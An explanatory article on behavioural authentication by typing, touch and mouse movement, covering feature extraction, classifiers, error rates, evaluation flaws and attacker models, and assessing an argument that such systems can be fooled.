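# Why machine-learning authentication by typing, touch and mouse movement can be fooled

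## What it means to authenticate someone by behaviour

Behavioural authentication checks who is using a computer or phone from the way they type, swipe the screen or move the mouse. It is a branch of biometrics, the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, whose better-known forms use the face or iris. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the rules for online identity from the US standards agency NIST, includes keystroke patterns, typing speed, screen pressure and mouse movements among biometric characteristics. A person's behavioural fingerprint is the set of such measurements that a system uses to recognise them.

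Authenticating people by typing rhythm needs no hardware beyond the keyboard, causes them no extra trouble and works at a distance, according to *Keystroke Dynamics*, a research survey by Shadman, Wahab and colleagues (2023). They also judged that its real-world use had so far been limited. Current uses include spotting fraud in sessions already open and verifying students during online examinations, according to Mattukat and Lichter (2026) in *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns*.

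The measurements have two properties that a password lacks. They are fuzzy, meaning that they differ each time the same person produces them, so a system can demand only an approximate match. They are also mutable, meaning that whoever produces or submits the input can change them. Garcia, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Black-Box Attacks Against Model-based Authentication*, argued that these properties leave such systems open to deception, and that a majority vote over several samples makes deception harder but not impossible. Whether they were right depends on what these systems decide and how researchers count the mistakes.

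### Two questions and two moments

In authentication, someone claims to be a particular person, such as Anna, and the system accepts or rejects the claim. In identification, nobody makes a claim, and the system has to work out which of the people on file is present. Shadman and colleagues describe this as matching the input to the most similar profile in the database. A system that always picks the closest match will name someone even when a stranger sits down, whereas an authentication system has to be able to reject everyone. An authentication system may still run an identification model internally and report only whether the result agrees with the claimed name, so the person at the keyboard sees "accept" or "reject" either way.

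A system can check a user's behaviour once or continuously. At login, it can time the keystrokes of the password, so that a thief who knows the password must also type it like its owner. Continuous authentication compares the user's behaviour with a stored profile throughout the session after login. It guards against someone else taking over an open session, which a login check cannot do.

Mattukat and Lichter class continuous behavioural checking as a subsidiary technique, which supports a main login but does not replace it. NIST similarly says a service may monitor typing cadence during a session, but allows biometrics for authentication only together with a physical authenticator that the user possesses. When behavioural checks are used this way, fooling one seldom opens an account by itself, but it removes the safeguard against a person who already has the password, the device or the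 open session.

### From keystrokes to a decision

Authentication begins with enrolment, in which the system records the user's behaviour and builds a reference from it. Each recorded piece of behaviour, such as a typed password, swipe or mouse movement, is a sample. The amount of enrolment needed varies between systems. In *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) had 85 people type each of 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks. In their main configuration, each person's reference for each password came from five enrolment sessions.

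The next step is feature extraction, in which the software turns the raw record into a list of numbers called a feature vector. For typing, the raw record is a series of key presses and releases with their times. Typical features are how long each key stays down and the time between one key and the next. One representation that Parkinson and colleagues used yields 6*n* − 6 numbers for a password of *n* characters, so a ten-character password becomes a list of 54 numbers.

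A classifier then compares the new vector with what it has learned about the claimed user. The simplest kind measures how far each number lies from the user's average, divides by how much that number usually varies, and adds up the results. A machine-learning classifier learns a boundary between two classes of examples. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) describes the usual procedure, in which the target user's vectors form the positive class and a selection of other users' vectors forms the negative class.

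Many classifiers produce a similarity score, and someone has to choose the threshold for accepting it. If the score falls below the threshold, the system rejects the person or, in continuous authentication, asks for further proof or ends the session.

### Counting the errors

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other people's samples that a system wrongly accepts, and the false reject rate (FRR) is the share of the genuine user's samples that it wrongly rejects. The FPR is also called the "false accept rate" or "false match rate", and the FRR is also called the "false non-match rate".

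Suppose that testers run 1,000 genuine samples and 1,000 samples from other people through a system that scores similarity from 0 to 1. With invented but plausible counts, three settings of the threshold might give:

| Threshold | Genuine samples rejected | FRR | Other people's samples accepted | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | 2% | 200 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 8% | 80 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 250 | 25% | 10 | 1% |

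The classifier is the same in every row. A stricter threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the real user more often. At a threshold of 0.6, the rates of accepting strangers and rejecting the real user are both 8%, which is the system's equal error rate (EER). Researchers like the EER because it summarises a system in one number, but a system can run at other thresholds, and a bank and a games site would probably choose different ones.

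Measured error rates for typed passwords are worse than in this example. Across four classifiers, Parkinson and colleagues found EERs between 14.6% and 27.2% when the test samples came from the same week as enrolment, and between 25.5% and 37.1% seven weeks later. By comparison, NIST requires biometric authenticators to have a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate under 5%. Longer stretches of typing seem to help. Shadman and colleagues cite a continuous system for online examinations with an average EER of 2%, but it was tested on different data, so the improvement can't be attributed to longer text alone.

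### Who the impostors are

The false positive rate (FPR) depends on whose samples the testers use as impostor attempts. In the password experiment, each test group had about 17 people, and the researchers compared one person's reference with the typing of up to 16 others. The others typed the same password in their ordinary way, without trying to imitate anyone.

Security researchers use the term "zero-effort impostor" for someone other than the genuine user who behaves naturally and does not try to fool the system. *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (2020) gives the examples of a curious office colleague and a stranger who finds a misplaced device. It is useful to know how often such people get in, but the rate depends on who is chosen as an impostor. *GANTouch* (2022), a study of continuous authentication by touch, therefore draws its zero-effort impostors both from the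 dataset that supplied the genuine users and from other datasets.

The false positive rate (FPR) can understate the risk from a deliberate attacker. NIST restricts the use of biometrics partly because the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". Zhao and colleagues add that treating the FPR as an attacker's chance of success assumes the attacker is a human using the same touchscreen or camera as everyone else. A program that submits feature vectors directly can try ones that no human would produce, and some of these may fall in the model's acceptance region, the part of the space of possible feature vectors that it accepts as a given user. If the attacker can also type naturally, the FPR is closer to their minimum chance of success than their maximum, because they can still do that when other methods fail.

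Repeated attempts help a deliberate attacker more than a zero-effort impostor. NIST allows five consecutive failures before it requires delays, or ten if the system has a qualifying test for fake samples. At a false positive rate of 8%, five independent attempts would have about a 34% chance of at least one success. A zero-effort impostor's attempts are not independent, because a rhythm that differs from the owner's on the first try will probably still differ on the fifth. An attacker can avoid this limitation by deliberately varying the input.

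Even so, much of the older literature reports only the zero-effort figure. *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* found that most work on biometric authentication for mobile devices showed that an idea was feasible with a few subjects and included no attack scenario.

### What an attacker may have

Attackers differ first in what they know about behaviour. The least informed have no samples of anyone's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues study such an attacker, who knows the target's username, the number of features and the range of values each can take.

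An attacker can do better with data about other people, which is often easy to get because researchers publish datasets. Such data shows how people generally type or swipe, but not how the target does. *GANTouch* simulates what it calls a population attack by taking the mean and spread of every feature across such data and generating 10,000 artificial vectors from them for each model under attack. *WACA* (2018), which authenticates typists using a wearable device, considers a bot trained on typical data from a large population.

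Recordings of the target are even more valuable, but their quality varies a good deal. *BeeHIVE* (2022), a paper on recognising people by how they handle household objects, distinguishes attackers who have watched the target in person from attackers who have a video. Neither has exact timings. Malware that logs keystrokes can capture them, and its operator can then replay them. *LABBA* (2026) lists mimicry, replay, AI-generated data and theft of the stored reference as separate threats.

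How easily an attacker can fool the system also depends on what it returns. With decision-only access, the attacker submits inputs and sees only accept or reject; each answered submission is a query. Zhao and colleagues hold that a biometric system should reveal no more than this. If it also returned its confidence, an attacker could alter an input a little at a time, keep every change that raised the confidence, and gradually get closer to acceptance. An attacker who has a copy of the model is in the strongest position, because testing inputs on a private copy uses no queries and triggers no lockout.

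Attackers can have different combinations of these advantages. One may hold a public dataset but have decision-only access, while another may have a good recording but no way to submit it except by typing. Attackers also differ in resources. *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* rates them separately by capability and effort, and reports a growing number of attacks that need little skill but a lot of computing power. A claim that a system "resists attack" therefore means almost nothing unless it specifies the attacker.

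### The argument from fuzzy and mutable features

Garcia and colleagues begin with an ideal. A perfect system would contain a function *F* that takes a feature vector and a claimed identity, returns 1 for every vector the rightful owner will ever produce, and returns 0 for everything else. A real system has only a learned approximation to *F*. Their case for expecting trouble, set out as premises, runs as follows:

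1. Systems of this kind rely on mutable features, which act as fuzzy indicators of identity.
2. The model can therefore only estimate who someone is, over the whole space of possible feature vectors, and it may get some of them wrong.
3. Because single samples are weak evidence, a system may need many of them, and designers generally combine the results by majority vote: they classify the samples separately and accept the person only if more than half pass.
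4. The vote makes an attack harder, since the attacker has less control over the model during queries.
5. In the worst case, an attacker can still exploit the mutable features to make the estimate come out wrong.

The first premise combines two properties, fuzziness and mutability, and one can hold without the other. Hardly anyone would dispute the empirical claim that typing is fuzzy, but how much it varies is an open question. Mutability depends on the route of attack. Software that submits timings can submit any values, while a person trying to type in somebody else's rhythm may be unable to do so.

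Premise 2 follows almost by logic alone from the fuzzy features and the finite set of training samples. Only measurements on actual models can show how large the errors are and whether an attacker could find them.

The third premise, about engineering practice, has little support. The only system cited for it, by Bates and colleagues in 2014, identifies computers rather than people, using the computers' USB hardware and firmware. Systems can also use several samples without voting. Zhao and colleagues note that continuous systems do better when they average a set of feature vectors and decide once.

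Premise 4 needs testing because the benefit of a vote depends on whether the samples must differ. Having to pass with five different samples is a real obstacle, but the vote adds almost nothing if the system accepts the same vector five times.

The argument then depends on how one reads premise 5. If it includes the words "in the worst case", one successful attack on one system makes it true, and it would be surprising if none existed. A designer needs to know how often attacks succeed, how many queries they take, and what knowledge of the target they require, which is harder to establish. Garcia and colleagues ran their own tests on USB timings and photographs of faces, so the evidence for typing, touch and mouse movement has to come from other experiments.

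## How typing, touch and mouse movement are turned into a decision

Keyboards, touchscreens and mice all produce a log of timestamped events, but researchers have not settled on one way of turning that log into a feature vector. *Adaptability of current keystroke and mouse behavioral biometric systems*, a 2026 survey of 81 articles by Subash, Song and colleagues, found that typing systems rely mostly on a few intervals between key events. Mouse systems vary more because their designers must first decide where one movement ends and the next begins.

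### Keystrokes

Hold time is the interval between pressing a key and releasing it. Flight time is the interval between releasing one key and pressing the next. Suppose someone types "cat" and the clock starts at the first press (the times are invented):

| Key | Pressed | Released | Hold time | Flight time to next key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 ms | 95 ms | 95 ms | 45 ms |
| a | 140 ms | 250 ms | 110 ms | −20 ms |
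| t | 230 ms | 310 ms | 80 ms | none |

The second flight time is negative because the typist pressed "t" 20 milliseconds before letting go of "a". Definitions of flight time vary. *Type2Branch* (González, Stragapede and colleagues, 2024) measures it from one press to the next, which would give 140 and 90 milliseconds here.

Many of the features can be calculated from others. For example, the hold time of "c" plus the flight time to "a" equals the press-to-press time. The representation that Parkinson and colleagues used for passwords would produce 12 numbers for "cat", although five intervals determine them all. An attacker who submits feature vectors directly could therefore send intervals that no keyboard could have produced, and the system would detect this only if it checked that they add up correctly.

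On a phone, the log can also include where the finger landed, how hard it pressed, how much of the screen it covered, and how the phone moved in the hand.

In a fixed-text system, the user types the same string every time, so each position in the vector always measures the same thing and the classifier can compare vectors directly. With free text, the positions no longer match, because an email and a search query contain different letters in a different order. A system can compare only the letter pairs that occur in both texts, such as "t" followed by "h", but short texts share few pairs. In *Recurrent neural network-based user authentication for freely typed keystroke data* (2018), this was the main reason older pair-based methods did worse than the alternatives. A system can also give a neural network the whole sequence, including the identity of each key.

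Many large datasets use a compromise in which participants read, memorise and type a new sentence each time. González and colleagues say that such transcribed text works as well as freely composed text for training a system and is easier for participants to provide.

### Swipes

A touchscreen typically reports the finger's position 60 times a second, or up to 120 on some newer phones. Each report contains the horizontal and vertical coordinates, the time, the pressure and the area of contact. *FETA* (Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues, 2022), a study of how researchers test touch-based systems, shows one swipe recorded as nine such reports. The finger lands at *x* = 255, *y* = 327 and lifts 320 milliseconds later at *x* = 54, *y* = 337.

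Several features can be calculated from that record with simple arithmetic. The finger ended 201 pixels from where it started, so its average speed was about 630 pixels a second. It moved left, within three degrees of the horizontal. The distances between neighbouring points add up to about 205 pixels, so the swipe was almost straight. Its speed varied, with the finger covering only 2 pixels in the first 43 milliseconds but 24 pixels in 18 milliseconds near the end. The pressure reading rose from 0.42 to 0.64, then fell to 0.18 as the finger left the screen. A feature vector for a swipe consists of numbers like these, usually with the start and end positions as well.

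Georgiev and colleagues discard records with fewer than three points and those that stay within five pixels of the start, because these are probably taps. They also scale positions to the screen's resolution and classify horizontal swipes separately from vertical scrolls.

Even after this preparation, the numbers depend on the phone as well as the person. Most Android phones estimate pressure from the area of contact, whereas the iPhones that Georgiev and colleagues studied had a pressure sensor. The researchers trained a classifier to tell which of nine iPhone models a swipe came from. For people who were not in its training data, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

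Some recent systems use more than the touchscreen. *BioMoTouch* (2026) combines touch with motion data, and *FingerSlid* (2025) senses a sliding finger through vibration.

### Mouse movements

A mouse log records the cursor's coordinates, the time and the type of event, such as a move, press or release. It continues throughout the session, so software has to cut it into segments. Subash and colleagues describe the usual ways to do this. A point-and-click segment is movement with little or no pause that ends in a click. Movement that ends without a click is a separate segment, which software usually finds by looking for gaps in the timestamps. A drag-and-drop segment starts when the user presses the button and ends when they release it.

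Other researchers ignore what the user was doing and cut the log after a fixed number of movement events. Subash and colleagues cite one study that used three events and another that used ten. Li, Devlen and Hou (2026) use 125 in *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*.

An invented three-point segment shows how the features are calculated. The cursor starts at (100, 100), is at (130, 140) after 50 milliseconds and is at (190, 140) after 80 milliseconds.

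- **Speed:** the first step covers 50 pixels in 50 milliseconds, or 1,000 pixels a second. The second covers 60 pixels in 30 milliseconds, or 2,000 pixels a second.
- **Acceleration:** this is the change in velocity divided by the time it took. With more points, one can also compute jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.
- **Angle:** the first step runs at 53 degrees to the horizontal and the second runs along it, so the cursor turned by 53 degrees at the middle point.
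- **Curvature:** this relates the change of direction to the distance travelled. A sharp corner gives a high value and a wide arc a low one.
- **Straightness:** the path is 110 pixels long, but its ends are only 98 pixels apart. The ratio is 0.90, and a perfectly straight path would give 1.

If the segment ends in a click, the pause between stopping and clicking is another feature. A real segment has many more points, and a system can keep the mean, maximum and spread of each quantity. The six earlier systems that Li and colleagues list used between 13 and 144 features.

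### From features to accept or reject

The simplest classifier measures the distance from the user's averages, which form a stored template. Parkinson and colleagues used the scaled Manhattan distance:

*d*(*x*) = |*x*₁ − *m*₁| / *s*₁ + |*x*₂ − *m*₂| / *s*₂ + …

Here *x*₁ is the first feature of the new sample, and *m*₁ and *s*₁ are the user's average and usual variation for it. Suppose Anna's average hold times for "cat" are 90, 105 and 85 milliseconds, each varying by about 10, and her average flight times are 50 and −10 milliseconds, each varying by about 20. The sample in the keystroke table then has a distance of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 2.25. A sample with hold times of 120, 85 and 110 milliseconds and flight times of 90 and 60 milliseconds would have a distance of 13. With a threshold of 5, the system would accept the first sample and reject the second.

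This method handles unfamiliar vectors well because the further a vector lies from the template, the wider the margin by which the system rejects it. If a program submits a hold time of five seconds, for example, that feature alone adds almost 500 to the distance.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates the user's samples from other people's with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. If the two groups overlap, some samples can fall on the wrong side. An SVM can learn from very little data. Shadman and colleagues describe a system for typed passphrases that trained an SVM on five samples from each user.

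A flat boundary divides the whole feature space in two, and both halves go on for ever. The SVM will therefore accept an absurd vector if it lies on the user's side, and its score rises with the distance from the boundary. Many systems use a curved boundary instead, often by means of a Gaussian kernel, a function that measures similarity to particular training samples:

*f*(*x*) = *a*₁*K*(*x*, *x*₁) + *a*₂*K*(*x*, *x*₂) + … + *b*

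In this formula, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are training samples, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are their weights (positive for the user and negative for others), and *K* falls towards zero as the new vector moves away from a training sample. For vectors far from all the training data, every term except *b* is close to zero. The system therefore gives all such vectors nearly the same score, and accepts them only if *b* is above the threshold.

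A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree classifies a vector through a series of tests, such as whether the hold time of "c" is below 100 milliseconds and whether the next flight time is below 60. The forest's score is the share of trees that classify the vector as the user's. Training sets the cut-offs within the range of the training data, so the trees cannot distinguish between values beyond the outermost cut-off. If the highest cut-off for a hold time is 180 milliseconds, a key held for 190 milliseconds and a key held for an hour produce the same result. The score does not show whether a vector resembles the training data, and it may be high for one that does not.

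The choice of input can change this behaviour. Parkinson and colleagues also tested gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They gave the trees the absolute differences between two feature vectors, rather than a single vector, and trained them to predict whether the same person had produced both. Large differences in the training data came mostly from impostors, so these trees should reject a wild vector, which differs greatly from the stored one, more readily than trees that use the features themselves.

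A neural network computes its score through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer. Training adjusts the weights until the output separates genuine samples from others. Li and colleagues built a single network that outputs a separate score between 0 and 1 for each enrolled user. The system uses only the score for the claimed identity.

Neural networks can also learn their own features. Li and colleagues turned each mouse segment into a picture and gave it to networks that other researchers had trained on photographs. One kind of picture showed the path of the cursor. Another was a grid in which the cell in row *i* and column *j* showed the distance between the cursor's positions at events *i* and *j*, with colours for velocity. Adding speed to the drawing of the path lowered the EER on one dataset from 14.84% to 9.63%, so speed contained a good deal of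 information about identity that the shape of the path did not.

For typing, the leading method is to learn an embedding, a short list of numbers that stands for a whole sequence of keystrokes. *TypeNet* (2020) trained a network on pairs of typing samples, so that two samples from one person ended up close together and samples from different people far apart. Many later systems use groups of three samples: an anchor *a*, a sample *p* from the same person and a sample *n* from someone else. The penalty in training is

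max(0, *d*²(*a*, *p*) − *d*²(*a*, *n*) + *α*)

where *d* is the distance between two embeddings and *α* is a safety margin. The penalty disappears once the other person's sample is further away than the same person's by at least that margin. To enrol someone new, the system stores embeddings of a few of their samples and does not have to train again. It then accepts later samples whose embeddings are close enough.

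González and colleagues add several components to this scheme. For each keystroke, their network receives the key, the hold time, the press-to-press time and two numbers that measure how far these timings depart from those a model of the general population would produce for the same text. One branch of the network detects short patterns, and the other processes the whole sequence. In a smaller version built for comparison, the two branches together had an EER of 6.51%, against 6.88% and 7.83% for the individual branches. A new training penalty, which compares many users at once, improved accuracy more than any other component they tested.

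None of this training covers input that no person would produce. Networks commonly use the rectified linear unit, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone. In these networks, the score eventually changes at a constant rate as a vector moves further in one direction, so the network can become more certain as the vector becomes less realistic. An embedding system measures distance, but only after the network has transformed the input. The system of González and colleagues scales every embedding to a length of one, so even nonsense input lands on the same sphere as real users' typing and might land near a real user's embedding.

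Cleaning the input can hide how abnormal it was. González and colleagues capped every timing at 10 seconds. Parkinson and colleagues went further and moved outlying timings to a limit computed from the training participants. These limits make sense for a user who pauses to answer the phone, but they also turn an impossible timing into a merely unusual one before it reaches the classifier, which weakens the protection that a distance measure would otherwise give.

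No type of classifier is always the most accurate on ordinary human input. In Parkinson and colleagues' password experiment, using samples from the same week as enrolment, a Transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) had the lowest EER at 14.6%. The boosted trees had 17.2%, the scaled Manhattan distance 21.0% and a recurrent network modelled on TypeNet 27.2%. The distance measure beat one of the two neural networks, which had learned from only about 51 people. Georgiev and colleagues got their best results for swipes with an SVM.

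### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest public test of typing, the Keystroke Verification Challenge. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland collected the data by asking volunteers to type 15 sentences each through a website. The organisers tested systems on 15,000 people who used desktop keyboards and 5,000 who used phones, none of whom had contributed to the official training data. For each person, a system received five sentences for enrolment and then judged, one sentence at a time, whether the same person had typed it. Half the impostor attempts came from people of the same gender and age group as the user.

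Eight teams took part, and González and colleagues' system won both contests, with EERs of 3.33% on desktops and 3.61% on phones. The weakest system's EERs were 10.85% and 11.83%. A TypeNet network scored 6.76% on desktops, about a quarter of the error rate of the TypeNet imitation in the password experiment. The contest provided longer texts and far more training data, which probably explains much of the difference.

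Smaller datasets give a wider range of results. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (Dibya, Minar and colleagues, 2026) reports an EER of 3.77% on GREYC, a French set of fixed passphrases, and 10.05% on free text from the Buffalo dataset. González and colleagues also adapted their desktop system to Clarkson II, a collection of everyday typing that researchers recorded over two and a half years without assigning tasks. The EER was 9.10%, even with a separate threshold for each user. That figure comes from only ten people, but the data are closer than copied sentences to what a continuous system would receive at work.

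For touch, the most informative figures still come from a 2022 study by Georgiev and colleagues, who collected more than a million swipes from 470 people over up to 31 days, and a smaller set from 45 people in a laboratory. Under realistic conditions, the EER for a single swipe was 13.8%. *FingerSlid* reports 95.9% accuracy for legitimate users on a phone and 93.1% on a watch. These are false reject rates of 4.1% and 6.9%, which are hard to interpret without the false accept rates at the same threshold.

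Mouse datasets are much smaller. Li and colleagues used four public ones, each with 10 to 28 people. The Balabit participants worked on remote computers, the TWOS participants played a stock-trading game, and people in the other two datasets did their ordinary tasks. The mouse figures in the table come from the version that combines the distance grid with velocity and the cursor's on-screen position.

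| Behaviour | Tested by | Dataset and number of people | Behaviour per decision | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, desktop | Stragapede and colleagues | Aalto, 15,000 | One sentence | 3.33% |
| Typing, phone | Stragapede and colleagues | Aalto, 5,000 | One sentence | 3.61% |
| Typing, fixed text | Dibya and colleagues | GREYC, 133 | One passphrase | 3.77% |
| Typing, free text | Dibya and colleagues | Buffalo, 148 | A stretch of free typing | 10.05% |
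| Typing, fixed text | Parkinson and colleagues | Their own, 85 | One password of 6–12 characters | 14.6–27.2% |
| Touch (2022) | Georgiev and colleagues | Their own, 40 users of one phone model | One swipe | 13.8% |
| Mouse, impostors known from training | Li and colleagues | Balabit, 10 | 125 events | 5.21% |
| Mouse, unknown impostors | Li and colleagues | Balabit, 10 | 125 events | 12.70% |
| Mouse | Li and colleagues | TWOS, 24 | 125 events | 4.94% |
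| Mouse | Li and colleagues | ChaoShen, 28 | 125 events | 6.16% |
| Mouse | Li and colleagues | DFL, 21 | 125 events | 0.84% |

The last row does not show that people are easier to recognise by their mouse movements than by their typing, because a sentence, a swipe and 125 mouse events are different amounts of behaviour, and the tests differ in almost every other respect. Even the same method can give very different results on similar data. Parkinson and colleagues measured an EER of 21.0% with a Manhattan distance on fixed text, where earlier researchers had measured 9.6%. They attribute the gap to differences in the experiments, but could not tell which difference mattered most.

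The EER also doesn't measure how often a system rejects genuine samples when it is set to keep nearly all impostors out. When the winning desktop system in the typing contest accepts 1% of impostor samples, it rejects 12% of genuine ones. At an FPR of 0.1%, it rejects 44%, and its phone version rejects 64%. The NIST limit is ten times stricter, at 0.01%. Parkinson and colleagues tested short passwords and got much worse results. At an FPR of 1%, their four classifiers rejected 80% to 95% of genuine samples, averaged over all the weeks of the study.

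For continuous authentication, some researchers prefer a different measure. Subash and colleagues cite a proposal to count the keystrokes an impostor can type before the system locks them out, which is closer to what the owner of an open session would want to know.

Almost all these figures concern zero-effort impostors. Very few of the datasets the survey lists contain forgeries, in which one person tries to behave like another.

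### Evaluation choices that flatter the results

Georgiev and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of touch-based authentication, each with a new dataset, and found at least one questionable choice in every study. They used their own swipe data to measure how much each choice changed the result.

The most common problem was training the classifier on the same people who later acted as impostors. Suppose another participant, Ben, supplies some of the negative examples for Anna's classifier. If researchers later use Ben's remaining swipes as a break-in attempt, the classifier has already learned how Ben differs from Anna. A classifier would normally have no examples of a real thief's swipes. Four in five of the studies made this mistake. With 40 participants, it lowered the EER by 2.55 percentage points. The effect ranged from 0.3 to 6.9 points and was largest in small studies, because with 11 people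 each impostor supplies a tenth of the negative examples. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the other participants into two groups and using one for training and the other for attacks. *BioMoTouch* also uses different participants for training and testing.

The two Balabit rows in the table show a similar effect for the mouse. The EER was 5.21% when the impostors were the other nine users, whose movements the network had been trained on, and 12.70% when they were outsiders. The impostor sessions differed in other ways too, so this prior training may not explain the whole gap, but the higher figure is the better guide to how a stranger would fare. The other three mouse datasets have no such figure because the same people served as users and impostors.

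In many studies, the impostors used different device models from the user, so the classifier could reject them partly because of their hardware. This also makes the results look better than they would against someone who steals Anna's phone and swipes on it. For iPhone 7 owners, Georgiev and colleagues measured an EER of 11.8% when everyone had that model and 8.7% in an equally large group with mixed models. This objection does not apply to remote attackers, who may well be using another device.

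The very low error on the DFL mouse dataset may have a similar explanation. Its participants used their own computers, and the method of Li and colleagues scales each picture to the estimated size of the user's screen. In pictures that showed only the cursor's path, adding its position on the screen cut the EER on DFL from 9.85% to 0.82%. On ChaoShen, whose participants used the same mouse and monitor in a laboratory, the EER fell only from 17.76% to 14.42%. Against Balabit's outsiders, it rose from 20.67% to 23.55%, though not significantly. Li and colleagues suggest that the network learns which parts of the screen people favour, and that this knowledge does not carry over to strangers, but the network may also be recognising the users' screens.

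Researchers choose the threshold for the EER from the test results, whereas a system in service has to fix its threshold beforehand. When Georgiev and colleagues chose it from the training data, the error rose from 8.7% to 10.2%. The gap can be larger if each user has a separate threshold. The winning desktop system in the typing contest has an EER of 0.77% with separate thresholds and 3.33% with a shared one, but each separate threshold comes from the same 30 scores it has to separate. A real service could not choose a new user's threshold this way, because it would have no impostor attempts against that user.

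Researchers can also make a system look better by giving it more behaviour per decision. Combining 12 swipes, for example, brought the EER below 3%. This is legitimate as long as they report how many swipes they combined. However, 20 swipes took about 14 seconds in this study, and an impostor could use the phone during that time. Small studies can make a system look worse than it is. Going from 40 to 400 participants lowered the EER from 9.14% to 8.41%, apparently because the classifier had a greater variety of other people to learn from.

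To measure the combined effect of these flaws, Georgiev and colleagues ran one experiment with mixed phones, familiar impostors and randomly chosen training swipes, and another without these flaws. Each had 40 participants. The EER was 4.9% with the flaws and 13.8% without them. The flaws lowered the EER for all four types of classifier they tried, by 8.9 to 10.4 percentage points.

Choosing training swipes at random lowers the measured error because the classifier can train on swipes recorded after the ones it is tested on. If researchers pool all of Anna's sessions and pick training samples at random, the classifier has examples from every day on which they later test it. Random selection gave an EER of 6.4%, compared with 10.1% when researchers trained on earlier sessions and tested on later ones. Training on the first half of a session and testing on the second half gave the lowest EER,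 5.6%. Li and colleagues similarly split every session in three of their mouse datasets, training on the first two thirds and testing on the rest.

The typing contest has the same limitation, although it was large and kept the test participants separate. Each volunteer typed all 15 sentences in one sitting on one device. The 3.33% therefore measures how well a system can recognise people who enrolled on the same keyboard shortly before.

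## Fuzzy features: variation within one person

Nobody types a password twice with exactly the same timing, even on the same keyboard a minute later, so a system has to accept approximate matches. *Revisiting Fuzzy Signatures* (2021), a paper on cryptographic signatures made with biometric data, defines an acceptance region AR(*x*) for each enrolled reading *x*. A later reading *x*′ matches if it lies inside that region. For the text of a password, the region contains only *x* itself.

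For each account, a login page accepts only one of about 6.6 quadrillion possible passwords of eight printable characters. A system that accepts key hold times from 80 to 120 milliseconds, measured to the nearest millisecond, accepts 41 values, and many people hold keys for that long without trying.

A password system rejects an attempt with one wrong character, but in a behavioural system a close match in some features can make up for a poor match in others. Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI*, compare this to the difference between AND and OR in logic. The comparison is slightly overstated, since most classifiers add up the evidence rather than accept someone for a single good feature, but an attacker does have less to get right than with a password.

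A fuzzy extractor is a cryptographic method that turns a fuzzy reading into an exact key. *Wrangling Entropy* (2025) proposes using it for typing rhythm and mouse movement. At enrolment, the extractor takes a sample *w* and produces a random key *K* and some public helper data *P*. Later it reproduces *K* from *P* and a fresh sample *w*′ if *w*′ is close enough to *w*. The system can then discard the original sample, which protects the user if someone steals the database. The extractor does not make the match any stricter, because any sample close enough to *w* still produces *K*.

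### Noise, context and drift

Three things make a person's measurements vary, and one can write them as a sum:

*x* = *m* + *c* + *d* + *e*

Here *m* is the person's average at enrolment, *c* is the effect of the current context (such as the device, posture, task or tiredness), *d* is the drift since enrolment, and *e* is noise that changes from one keystroke to the next. Collecting more behaviour reduces only the noise. Averaging 25 readings with independent noise cuts the spread of that noise to a fifth, but a new keyboard or two months of drift shifts all 25 readings together.

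*Insights from BB-MAS* (2019) reports typing times for 117 people who used a desktop keyboard, a tablet and a phone. The table shows the typical person's average in milliseconds, followed by the standard deviation of that person's timings. If timings follow a bell curve, about 68% of them lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

| Feature | Desktop | Tablet | Phone |
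|---|---|---|---|
| Hold time of "e" | 123 ± 58 | 85 ± 20 | 90 ± 18 |
| Hold time of "t" | 116 ± 54 | 76 ± 20 | 81 ± 16 |
| Flight time from "t" to "h" | 63 ± 88 | 111 ± 79 | 121 ± 74 |
| Flight time from "e" to the space bar | 96 ± 167 | 199 ± 194 | 162 ± 170 |

On a desktop keyboard, both flight times vary by more than their average. Some of this variation comes from pauses to think, because participants answered questions as well as copying text, and the researchers removed only pauses longer than two seconds. The same letters also occurred in many different words, which added to the variation. Timings for a familiar password would probably vary less.

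Some people are also more consistent than others. In *Multimodal EEG and Keystroke Dynamics Based Biometric System Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), ten people each typed one password 500 times over ten sessions. Of two people compared, one had stable hold times and the other had varying ones. The hyphen in the password had a large standard deviation for most of the group. Allowing everyone the same tolerance on every key would therefore be too strict for some people and too lax for others, so the scaled Manhattan distance divides each difference by the user's own usual variation.

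The table also shows that people held keys for less time on a phone or tablet than on a desktop keyboard, but took longer to reach the next key, probably because they typed with their thumbs. Suppose a phone profile for the typical person accepts hold times for "e" within two standard deviations of the mean, which is 54 to 126 milliseconds. If desktop timings follow a bell curve, only about 40% of the same person's presses of that key on a desktop would fall in that range.

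Changing computers seems to matter much less. Halfway through the eight-week password experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, a COVID-19 lockdown made participants switch from university computers to their own. The switch raised the chance of a wrong decision by only half a percentage point.

There is little evidence on how a person's state of mind affects their typing. *Keystroke Dynamics Authentication For Collaborative Systems* (2009) found that typing speed varied more across three sessions than within one, and attributed this to practice and changes in concentration. *An Investigation into Keystroke Dynamics and Heart Rate Variability* (2021) found little correlation between changes in typing speed and changes in heart-rate variability, an indirect measure of stress. It had only two participants, so it can't rule out an effect of stress.

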